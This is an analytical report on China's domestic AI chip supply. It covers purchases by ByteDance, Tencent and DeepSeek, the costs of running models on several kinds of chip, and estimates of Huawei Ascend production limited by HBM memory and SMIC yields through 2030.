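That same month, Baidu said it had trained its Qianfan-VL models entirely on P800s, with more than 5,000 chips working on a single job. That is about a sixth of the number in the 30,000-chip cluster. The models interpret images and text and range from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They build on open language models from Meta and Alibaba, so Baidu did not have to train their language abilities from nothing. This is good evidence that several thousand Kunlun chips can work together on one training run, but weaker evidence that they could produce a leading model from scratch.

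Alibaba makes a larger claim with less detail. On 19 November 2026 Eddie Wu said that the company was using its own chips to train the next generation of Qwen, and that they would "fully support" training at the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba did not say how many chips were involved, which stages of training they handled or whether Nvidia chips were also being used. The word "fully" suggests that the chips cannot yet handle all of this training.

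The V900 will not enter mass production until early 2027, so the Zhenwu chips now training Qwen must be mainly 810Es and M890s. Alibaba plans later Qwen models with five to ten trillion parameters, two to four times as many as Qwen3.8-Max. At the same 16 bytes per parameter, the largest would need at least 740 V900s just to hold its training state in memory. T-Head says 1,000 or more V900s can work as a single system.

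## Companies that buy from several chipmakers: ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance and Tencent buy most of their domestic chips from other companies, because neither has a chip business on the scale of Alibaba's T-Head. They compete with each other and with Alibaba for the output of Huawei and several smaller designers. Most evidence about their purchases comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and a reported "deal" can be anything from a first negotiation to chips already running in a data centre.

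### How a large buyer secures scarce chips

Companies usually test a batch of chips before placing an order. Huawei sent customers samples of its Ascend 950PR in January 2026. By March the tests had gone well enough for ByteDance and Alibaba to plan orders, according to The Standard's *Huawei’s new AI chip find favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*, a Reuters story with unnamed sources. Huawei had struggled to sell large numbers of its previous chip, the 910C, to private technology companies. Customers preferred the 950PR because it responded faster and was more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software.

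The buyer's engineers also have to port its models, which means rewriting the code that depends on the chip and checking that the models still give the same answers. If they start before the chips arrive, the company can use them right away instead of leaving new servers idle for months, but the work is wasted if the chips never come.

An advance order, often with a deposit, holds the buyer's place in the queue for chips. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly paid Huawei such deposits in April 2026. Late that month DeepSeek released its V4 model, optimised for Chinese chips, and all three companies contacted Huawei about new Ascend 950 orders, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026).

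A deposit does not increase the factory's output, though. In 2024 ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910B chips from Huawei but had received only about 30% of them when Reuters reported on the order, according to Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips*.

Ordering from several suppliers limits the damage from a shortfall like that one. If ByteDance had ordered 50,000 chips from Huawei and 50,000 from a second company that delivered in full, it would have received 65,000 chips instead of 30,000. But if both suppliers had used the same factory, and it had filled only 30% of each order, ByteDance would still have received 30,000. Chinese designers have few advanced factories to choose from, so having many suppliers gives less protection than it seems to.

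Some buyers also invest in a supplier, as Tencent has done with the chip designer Enflame. The money can keep a small designer in business until its next chip is ready, and a shareholder may hear about problems earlier than an ordinary customer. Developing its own chip gives a company more control over price and design and makes it less dependent on Huawei, a rival in cloud services, but the design work takes years.

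### ByteDance's orders from Huawei and Cambricon

ByteDance's purchases from Huawei have risen and fallen sharply. In 2024 it used the 910B for less demanding inference and planned to train a model on it that would be less powerful than its existing Doubao model, according to Capital Brief's *ByteDance taps Huawei chips for AI models amid US curbs*. In 2025 it bought almost no Ascend chips. For 2026 it planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on them, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei’s Ascend AI* (2025), a summary of a report on the Chinese trade site Icsmart. According to the report, ByteDance planned the increase because Nvidia's H20 had stopped arriving in April 2025 and use of Doubao and of ByteDance's cloud, Volcano Engine, was growing quickly.

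The 40 billion yuan looks too large to be for the 950PR alone. Reuters' sources put the price at about 50,000 yuan for the standard card and 70,000 for a version with faster memory, so ByteDance could buy 570,000 to 800,000 cards. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs to all its customers in 2026, with full shipments starting only in the second half of the year. Spending all the money on the 950PR would therefore have meant taking most of Huawei's production, which Alibaba, Tencent and others also wanted. Some of the money was probably for older chips, since Icsmart expected a first delivery soon after December 2025, before customers had samples of the 950PR. Some may also have been for servers and networking.

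Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer founded in 2016, sells accelerators and has no cloud business that competes with its customers. In December 2026, two unnamed people described Cambricon and Huawei as long-standing suppliers and said ByteDance would keep buying from them in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), another Reuters story. "Long-standing" implies that Cambricon has delivered chips, but the sources gave no quantities.

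In May 2026 ByteDance raised its planned capital expenditure for the year from a preliminary 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). If the Huawei plan stayed at 40 billion, Huawei would receive about a fifth of the new budget. Feng's sources said that domestic chips would get a larger share than before, but gave no percentage. One of them also attributed the increase partly to rising memory prices, so some of the extra money will pay for the same equipment at higher prices.

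### Smaller suppliers: Iluvatar CoreX and Baidu

On 15 June 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance was negotiating to buy at least 50,000 chips, mostly for inference, from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chip designer, for delivery that year. The terms were not final. ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026) summarises the Reuters report and adds analysts' estimate that Iluvatar's Zhikai inference chips sell for an average of 12,000 yuan each.

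Three days later, Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had already "quietly bought" tens of thousands of Iluvatar chips at a favourable price, again citing two unnamed people. Both accounts could be right if ByteDance had bought a first batch and was negotiating for more. On 25 June, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026), in the trade publication DIGITIMES, still called the purchase of 50,000 chips a "reported plan". ByteDance has probably ordered some Iluvatar chips, but none of these accounts confirms that all 50,000 have arrived.

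The deal means far more to Iluvatar than to ByteDance. At 12,000 yuan each, 50,000 chips cost 600 million yuan, or about 0.3% of ByteDance's planned spending for 2026. Iluvatar's revenue in 2025 was 1 billion yuan, and most of its chips had gone to government projects. The brokerage Huatai Securities expected it to ship more than 100,000 chips in 2026, up 139%, which implies about 42,000 in 2025, fewer than ByteDance's order alone. Iluvatar may well deliver late, because it would have to more than double its output to serve this one customer.

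ByteDance was also considering Baidu's Kunlun accelerators, according to *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ARY News. Baidu competes with ByteDance in chatbots and cloud services, so ByteDance would be buying from a rival, as it already does with Huawei. One source in the same story said that Tencent Cloud was already using Kunlunxin chips.

Liu's sources said that ByteDance was talking to several other domestic chipmakers. Analysts say Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame are among the smaller companies trying to win its orders. Testing many chips costs little compared with a budget of 200 billion yuan, and it gives ByteDance alternatives to mention when negotiating prices with Huawei.

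### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance has been developing its own accelerator for several years and intends to spend more on it in 2027, according to AsiaOne. Its plans were unclear in late 2026 because it was hiring outside designers and losing the head of its own team at about the same time.

In October ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek's custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A supplier adapts or designs a custom chip for a single customer, and how the two divide the design work varies. A chip that MediaTek designed would be foreign even if ByteDance were its only user. ServerNews also refers to an earlier report that ByteDance was buying millions of custom AI chips from the American company Qualcomm. The number of chips is a poor guide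 to computing power without their speeds, which American export rules limit.

Qualcomm is also helping ByteDance develop a server processor (CPU), which ByteDance aims to have ready in early 2027. Chen (2026) explains in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that the partnership is meant to speed up development and secure factory capacity. A CPU runs general programs and prepares work for the accelerators but does not replace them, so this project should not count as progress on ByteDance's accelerator.

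TechNode's *ByteDance's AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that Shi Yunfeng was leaving. Shi led ByteDance's teams for AI chips and for data processing units, which handle network and storage traffic in servers. His departure won't necessarily stop a project that employs many engineers, but it makes delays more likely.

The new American rule of that month is probably a bigger problem. TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are several generations behind those used for leading accelerators, according to AsiaOne. If ByteDance had planned to make its chip at TSMC or Samsung, it may have to redesign it for a Chinese factory, because each factory has its own design rules.

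ByteDance has also reportedly tried to secure substrates, the small layered boards that connect finished chips to the rest of the server. Chinese chip designers are competing for a limited supply of them. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. That is half of its planned capital expenditure for 2026, yet substrates normally make up a small share of a chip's cost. Unless ByteDance expects to make an enormous number of chips, the figure must include other things. The report is therefore better evidence that substrates are scarce than of how much ByteDance will spend.

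### Tencent's chips

Tencent is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and its managers answer analysts' questions every quarter, so its general position is better documented than that of ByteDance, which is private and does not have to answer them. Tencent's orders for domestic chips, however, are much less well documented than ByteDance's. Press reports give amounts for ByteDance's plans with Huawei and Iluvatar, but for Tencent they identify only the most important suppliers, not how many domestic chips it has ordered or received.

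In August 2025 Tencent said it had enough accelerators to train models for several years. But on the results call that November its president, Martin Lau, said a shortage of AI chips was holding back the cloud business, because Tencent used scarce chips itself before renting any to others (DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*). Tencent's third-quarter capital expenditure had fallen 24% from a year earlier to 13 billion yuan. Managers blamed the supply of chips and said their strategy had not changed (Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*).

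A year later, in the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital expenditure was more than six times as high, at 81.4 billion yuan, and exceeded the quarter's net profit of 65.1 billion. This suggests Tencent had found chips to buy, although the total also covers buildings and other equipment and does not separate domestic from foreign chips. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that heavy spending on computing will continue until 2028, but one of Reuters' sources expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026.

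On Tencent's November 2026 call, James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that inference could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, as Ganglani reported. Lau agreed that domestic suppliers should be able to cover inference, especially for Tencent's smaller and more efficient models, but said that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train under the new American rule.

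Mitchell's "limited number" could still be tens of thousands of chips or more, judging by the scale of Tencent's services. ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026) reports that the company's AI agent WorkBuddy has 10 million users and processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day. That is about 1.2 billion tokens a second, or roughly 12,000 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. This rate is plausible if most of the tokens are text the agent rereads, because a server can store and reuse its earlier work on the same text. It would be much harder to reach if the chips had to generate most of the tokens.

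Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2026 and will probably remain so in 2027, one person told Reuters. Enflame, founded in Shanghai in 2018, may also receive more money from Tencent. *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips* (Deng, 2026) lists Enflame among Tencent's investments, which range from model makers to chip designers. Tencent also unveiled its own inference chip, Zixiao, in 2021, but the Reuters story about its 2027 budget mentions only Huawei and Enflame.

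The same story gives the best indication of how much Tencent may buy. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia purchases, rentals and related hardware to domestic suppliers. At the prices above, 15 billion yuan, half of the planned minimum, would buy about 210,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 950PRs, or 29% to 40% of the number Huawei planned to ship to all customers in 2026.

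Tencent had not decided how much to move, and the sources doubted that Chinese factories could meet the demand. But the company has fewer alternatives than it did in the autumn. ServerNews reports that Oracle withdrew in November from the deal to rent Tencent about 100,000 chips. The site also cites reports of a new American ban on H200 sales to China, and of Beijing holding back hundreds of thousands of accelerators that had piled up in Hong Kong.

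### Which chips do which work

ByteDance and Tencent mostly buy domestic chips for inference. The table shows the furthest stage supported by evidence, and the purpose where sources give it.

| Buyer and chip | Furthest stage | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance: Huawei Ascend 910B | In use in 2024, with about 30% of the order delivered | Lighter inference; one training project planned |
| ByteDance: Huawei Ascend 950 series | Deposit reported in April 2026 | Mainly inference |
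| ByteDance: Cambricon | Past deliveries implied; quantities unknown | Not stated |
| ByteDance: Iluvatar | Order of tens of thousands reported in June 2026 | Mostly inference |
| ByteDance: Baidu Kunlunxin | Under consideration in June 2026 | Not stated |
| ByteDance: custom MediaTek chips | Advanced talks in October 2026 | Not stated |
| ByteDance: its own accelerator | In development; more spending planned for 2027 | Not stated |
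| Tencent: Huawei | Largest domestic supplier in 2026; quantities unknown | Inference, by managers' general account |
| Tencent: Enflame | Tencent is an investor and may buy more | Not stated |
| Tencent: Baidu Kunlunxin | In use, according to one source | Not stated |

ByteDance has used Chinese chips for training at least once. In December 2026 its research team, Seed, disclosed that it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on them, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026), which does not name the chipmaker. ByteDance described the work as preparation for larger training runs on the next generation of domestic chips, so it does not yet show that these chips can replace Nvidia's for its largest models. Iluvatar also makes a training series, Tiangai, but the reported order was mostly for inference.

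Using chips from several makers suits inference, since ByteDance can serve some Doubao users on Huawei chips and others on Cambricon chips. If a single training run used chips from different makers, the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones.

### What a mixed fleet costs in engineering

Every extra make of chip needs its own version of the software. A model consists of many small calculations called operators, and engineers have to write or tune the most important ones for each chip's memory and arithmetic units. They also have to adjust how chips exchange data, check the model's output and find faults that may appear on only one make. If ByteDance runs three large models on Nvidia, Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar chips, it has 12 combinations to maintain. Adding its own accelerator would bring the number to 15. When a model's design changes, engineers may have to repeat much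 of the tuning on every chip.

DeepSeek's work for the Ascend 950 shows how specific this tuning is. On 26 November 2026 it updated its FlashMLA software for one operator, sparse attention, in which the model compares each piece of text with only selected parts of the rest. The new version reached up to 98.5% of the chip's theoretical peak while processing users' input. This figure covers only that operator, while a whole model runs many others and also spends time moving data. DeepSeek publishes the code, so ByteDance and Tencent can reuse some of it when they serve models with a similar design.

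MiniMax, another Chinese AI lab, changed the model itself. Its M4 runs on both Huawei's 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890, according to Yicai's Chinese-language article. A model's record of the text it has already processed takes up a lot of the chip's memory. MiniMax cut this record to a quarter of its previous size per token and moved most of it to solid-state drives. MiniMax says the model then processed input about 4.5 times as fast and generated output eight times as fast. Changes like these can make up for scarce memory, but a company has to plan them before it trains the model.

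Porting models to a new make of chip is worthwhile only if the order is large enough. Suppose that porting ByteDance's models takes 30 engineers a year, at 1.5 million yuan each including overheads, for a total of 45 million yuan. Spread over 50,000 Iluvatar chips, that adds 900 yuan to each chip's 12,000-yuan price, or 7.5%. Spread over 5,000 chips, it adds 9,000 yuan, or 75%. The staffing is an assumption, but under any similar one, a small supplier's low price yields a real saving only if one buyer orders many chips or the chips work with existing Nvidia code.

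### DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 Huawei chips

DeepSeek is concentrating more on a single supplier, Huawei. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT accelerators at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites a September Bloomberg report. The 950DT is a version of the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI identifies as Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026.

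Huawei rates the 950 series at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half an H100, so the plan would equal about 80,000 H100e. DeepSeek's tuning results suggest a similar ratio. Its best result on the Ascend 950 was 425 trillion operations per second, or 98.5% of the peak, which implies a peak of about 430 trillion. If that is a 16-bit figure, as is usual for this operator, it is 44% of an H100's, and the total would be about 70,000 H100e. By either estimate, the site would have more than 20 times the computing power of the first 10,000 Zhenwu chips at Alibaba's Shaoguan site.

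DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and in September had no plan to train on them, so its choice is closer to those of ByteDance and Tencent than the size of the cluster suggests. Unlike them, DeepSeek can tune a small family of models for one type of chip and spread the cost over 160,000 chips. ByteDance has to support many more products, and at its size it would struggle to get enough chips from Huawei alone.

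DeepSeek risks getting its chips late from Huawei. In September the chips were still only planned, and the installation schedule depended on Huawei's production capacity. If Huawei at first delivered only 30% of them, as it did with ByteDance's order in 2024, DeepSeek would have 48,000 chips, or about 24,000 H100e. ByteDance could respond to such a delay by moving some of its work to Cambricon or Iluvatar chips, but DeepSeek would have to port its software first and then join the queue behind companies that had already paid deposits.

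## How many chips Chinese factories can supply

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei admitted that its customers want more chips than it can deliver (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei does not publish its output, so outsiders estimate it from factory capacity, memory supplies and leaks. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, puts 2026 production at 1.5 million Ascend chips. Memory supply is the main limit on production.

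### From wafer to finished chip

An accelerator starts as a pattern on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. SMIC prints dozens of identical logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, on each wafer and then cuts them apart. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced printing machines, so it makes the finest layers in several passes on older machines. This takes longer and leaves more room for error.

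Defects fall on a wafer at a roughly even density, so a larger die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those dies worked, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies usable. On the same assumption, 18% of dies would work for the Ascend 910C, which uses two of about 665 mm² each, and 35% for the newer 950, which uses two of about 400 mm² each.

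A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones. It would therefore give 14 working large dies, enough for seven 910Cs, or about 50 working small ones, enough for 25 of the 950s. Each 950 is slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. SMIC's real yields are not public, and designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Still, Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield.

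A different factory makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It thins dies of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers), stacks them and connects them with vertical wires. Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer bonded correctly 97% of the time, 78% of eight-layer stacks and 69% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires, and tests the finished chip. A 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and a failure at this stage can waste all ten. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. At that rate, Huawei would use 1,000 memory stacks to make 100 working 910Cs, compared with 800 if every package worked.

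### Four Ascend chips and two kinds of memory

The 910C joins two 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The 910B's speed and bandwidth in the table are half of the 910C's. The higher speed for the 910C comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and the lower one comes from Blablová and Rahman.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
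|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | About 380–400 at 16-bit | 64 GB | About 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 752–800 at 16-bit | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 at 8-bit; 2,000 at 4-bit | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8-bit; 2,000 at 4-bit | 144 GB or 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | 989 at 16-bit; 1,979 at 8-bit | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |

The two 950s use the same logic die, according to Converge Digest, but different memory. Huawei intended the 950PR for recommendation systems and prefill, the stage of inference when a model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and decode, the stage when the model generates its answer one token at a time.

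A model with 40 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 40 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it from memory to produce each new token. That takes 25 milliseconds on a 950PR and 10 on a 950DT, so the 950PR can make at most 40 passes through the model per second and the 950DT 100. One pass can serve many users at once, but the ratio between the two chips stays the same. In prefill, the chip instead processes the whole prompt together. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 800 trillion operations, which take 0.8 seconds at the chip's peak speed. Reading the parameters still takes only 25 milliseconds on a 950PR, so faster memory would hardly help.

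Slower memory therefore does little to limit the 950PR in the work Huawei chose for it, and it let Huawei start mass production early in 2026, when Chinese factories were making very little HBM. Huawei describes the memory in both chips as "proprietary HBMs". Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR because the chip's bandwidth is half the 910C's and, in a picture said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind used in phones and laptops. TrendForce notes that Huawei has not disclosed where or how the memory in either chip is made.

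### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI based its estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. In the last column, a 910C counts as about 0.79 H100e and a 950 as about 0.51, based on the peak speeds above.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or freed up by smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
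| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so its output would nearly double in 2026. Nvidia's 2026 output, estimated by the same method, is 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, and together they would have less than 4% as much computing power.

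About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or 34%, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. These chips provide a larger share of the computing power, about 43%, because most are 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei cannot count on repeating this part of its output.

The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the controls. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei. At 16 gigabytes per stack, Huawei's share comes to about 166 million gigabytes. Chips made up to the end of 2025 would have used about 122 million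 of those, and the remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs after packaging losses. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved part of the stockpile.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI derives them from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly diverted it to China, and calls the result "highly speculative". Without smuggled memory in either year, the total would fall to 1.27 million chips, or about 720,000 H100e.

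The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, was producing 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and was forecast to reach 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will reach 30,000 only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Much of the memory from the 2026 expansion would therefore appear in chips in 2027. These assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Dropping both would add 720,000 chips and bring Huawei to about 1.24 million H100e, still only 5% of Nvidia's output.

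CXMT could also miss the forecast. *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* (Tsai, April 2026) relayed Korean reports of a delay to HBM3, the generation of memory that the 950DT probably needs. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cited a Korean report from May that CXMT would start mass-producing eight-layer HBM3 in 2026 and twelve-layer stacks in 2027. If the April reports are right, Huawei could lose most of the 240,000 950DTs that use Chinese memory.

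The total of 1.5 million gets some support from a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship the same number of Ascends in 2026, but a company's expectations can be optimistic. According to an earlier news report that IEEE ComSoc reposted, Huawei's projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in storage and its own estimates of yield.

### Could SMIC make more?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would soon be able to make far more logic dies than Huawei could use. They estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They wrote that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

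The five million figure is a ceiling because reaching it, at the seven 910Cs per wafer used above, would take all 60,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers every month and leave none for phone processors or other designers' accelerators. Huawei needs far fewer wafers. At 25 chips per wafer, Epoch AI's 1.07 million 950s would take about 3,600 a month, or 6% of the capacity. If Huawei could get a third of the capacity, logic dies would be the limit only if fewer than nine of the 140 dies on each wafer worked.

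Yields that low are possible on a new process, and SMIC may not be able to make the 950 on all its advanced lines. McGuire saw the 950's lower performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling, and suggested that TSMC might have made nearly all the dies in earlier Ascends. That is possible, because TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of export controls, and by SemiAnalysis's count, the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed only about two million. Those shipments are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can make. The 950PR is a better test, and if Huawei ships close to 750,000 of them in 2026, SMIC's yields must be good enough.

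SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI roughly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected at most 300,000, and Epoch AI expected 240,000. Their totals differ because Epoch AI also counts the 950PRs, the rest of the stockpile and smuggled memory. In 2025 Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for large-scale inference and expected Huawei to run short of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Huawei got around LPDDR's limitations by using the slower memory in a chip that does only part of the inference work.

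Huawei's public claims are about sales. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is probably true, but Nvidia was selling so little there that it would be true even at half of Epoch AI's estimate.

### CXMT's expansion and its contracts

CXMT makes about 300,000 wafers a month at two factories in Hefei and one in Beijing. It plans to double that, partly with a new factory in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT wins $3 billion memory supply deal with Tencent, sources say* (2026). CXMT uses most of its capacity for ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply that about 9% would go to HBM in 2026, whereas the Korean report from May put the share at about 20%, which would be 60,000 of the current 300,000 wafers a month.

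Two platform companies have signed long contracts with CXMT:

- Tencent agreed in June 2026 to buy more than 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) of server memory. Reuters' sources disagreed on whether the contract runs for up to three years or up to five.
- ByteDance signed a five-year contract worth more than $7 billion in July, as IT之家's *消息称字节跳动与长鑫存储签署为期五年、价值超70亿美元的内存采购协议* (2026) reported, also from Reuters' sources.

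It is unclear whether Tencent's contract includes any HBM. Tencent and ByteDance had good reason to sign even if CXMT supplies no memory for accelerators, because every server also needs ordinary DRAM. The contract price of ordinary DRAM rose by about 95% in the first quarter of 2026. The contracts are small relative to CXMT's revenue, which SemiAnalysis expected to exceed $50 billion in 2026. ByteDance's purchases would average about $1.4 billion a year.

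High DRAM prices may slow the supply of HBM. CXMT made a net profit of 25 billion yuan on revenue of 50.8 billion in the first quarter, so moving wafers to HBM, where its yields are still uncertain, would mean giving up very profitable sales of ordinary DRAM. The government, which has backed CXMT since its founding in 2016, may want it to make HBM anyway.

CXMT also has to equip its new lines. It aims for 30% of the world DRAM market by 2030, up from about 8% in 2025, but *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) identifies access to advanced chipmaking tools as the bottleneck. Naura and other Chinese firms are developing their own machines for stacking HBM, according to *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (Tom's Hardware). CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan in its July stock-market listing, which will help pay for the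 expansion.

### Output to 2028 and 2030

Huawei has brought forward its next chips. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips As it Targets Nvidia* (2026). The previous roadmap had a single Ascend 960 at the end of 2027 and a 970 a year later. The training version, the 960DT, now comes first. If it needs HBM, as the 950DT does, Huawei will have to find that memory just after its stockpile has run out, so an early 2027 launch may bring few chips at first.

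Huawei aims for a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations in its new roadmap, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Better manufacturing can provide only a little of this. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. Part of the performance gain comes from faster arithmetic at low precision, which will help only the models that can use it. For the rest, Huawei needs larger dies or more dies in each chip, and either change reduces the number of chips per wafer.

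In the longer term, Huawei plans to use LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. Huawei says the method will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030, after several years of practice on phone chips. Stacking is much harder with large dies. In the yield example above, 12% of 800 mm² dies worked. If Huawei bonded such dies in pairs without testing them first, both dies would work in about 1% of pairs.

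For 2028, Epoch AI estimates how much Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM, leaving out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. The answer is about one million H100e a year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured the same way, Huawei's 2026 output is only the 120,000 H100e from 950DTs with Chinese memory, so this would be an eightfold increase. Two factors explain why it still leaves Huawei so far behind:

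| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | About 200 times | About 100 times |

By 2028, CXMT's growth would have closed most of the memory gap, and the weakness of each chip would matter almost as much as the remaining memory shortage. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. By that measure, its output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

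Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM, its 2028 output would rise to only about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

The projection for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that by the end of that year Chinese companies will start two million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Another estimate is much lower, at 1.4 million wafers a month. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The calculation also depends on the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. For Chinese buyers, the growth matters more than the comparison with Nvidia, and even the low end would be almost 14 times Huawei's total for 2026.

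### Who gets the chips

Huawei has responded to the shortage partly by keeping its chips in China. It had explored sales in countries including Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Days later, Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that the company had put those plans aside, and HardverFokusz's *Huawei* (2026) adds that the company plans almost no exports. This probably frees few chips for Chinese buyers, because Huawei had barely begun selling Ascend chips abroad.

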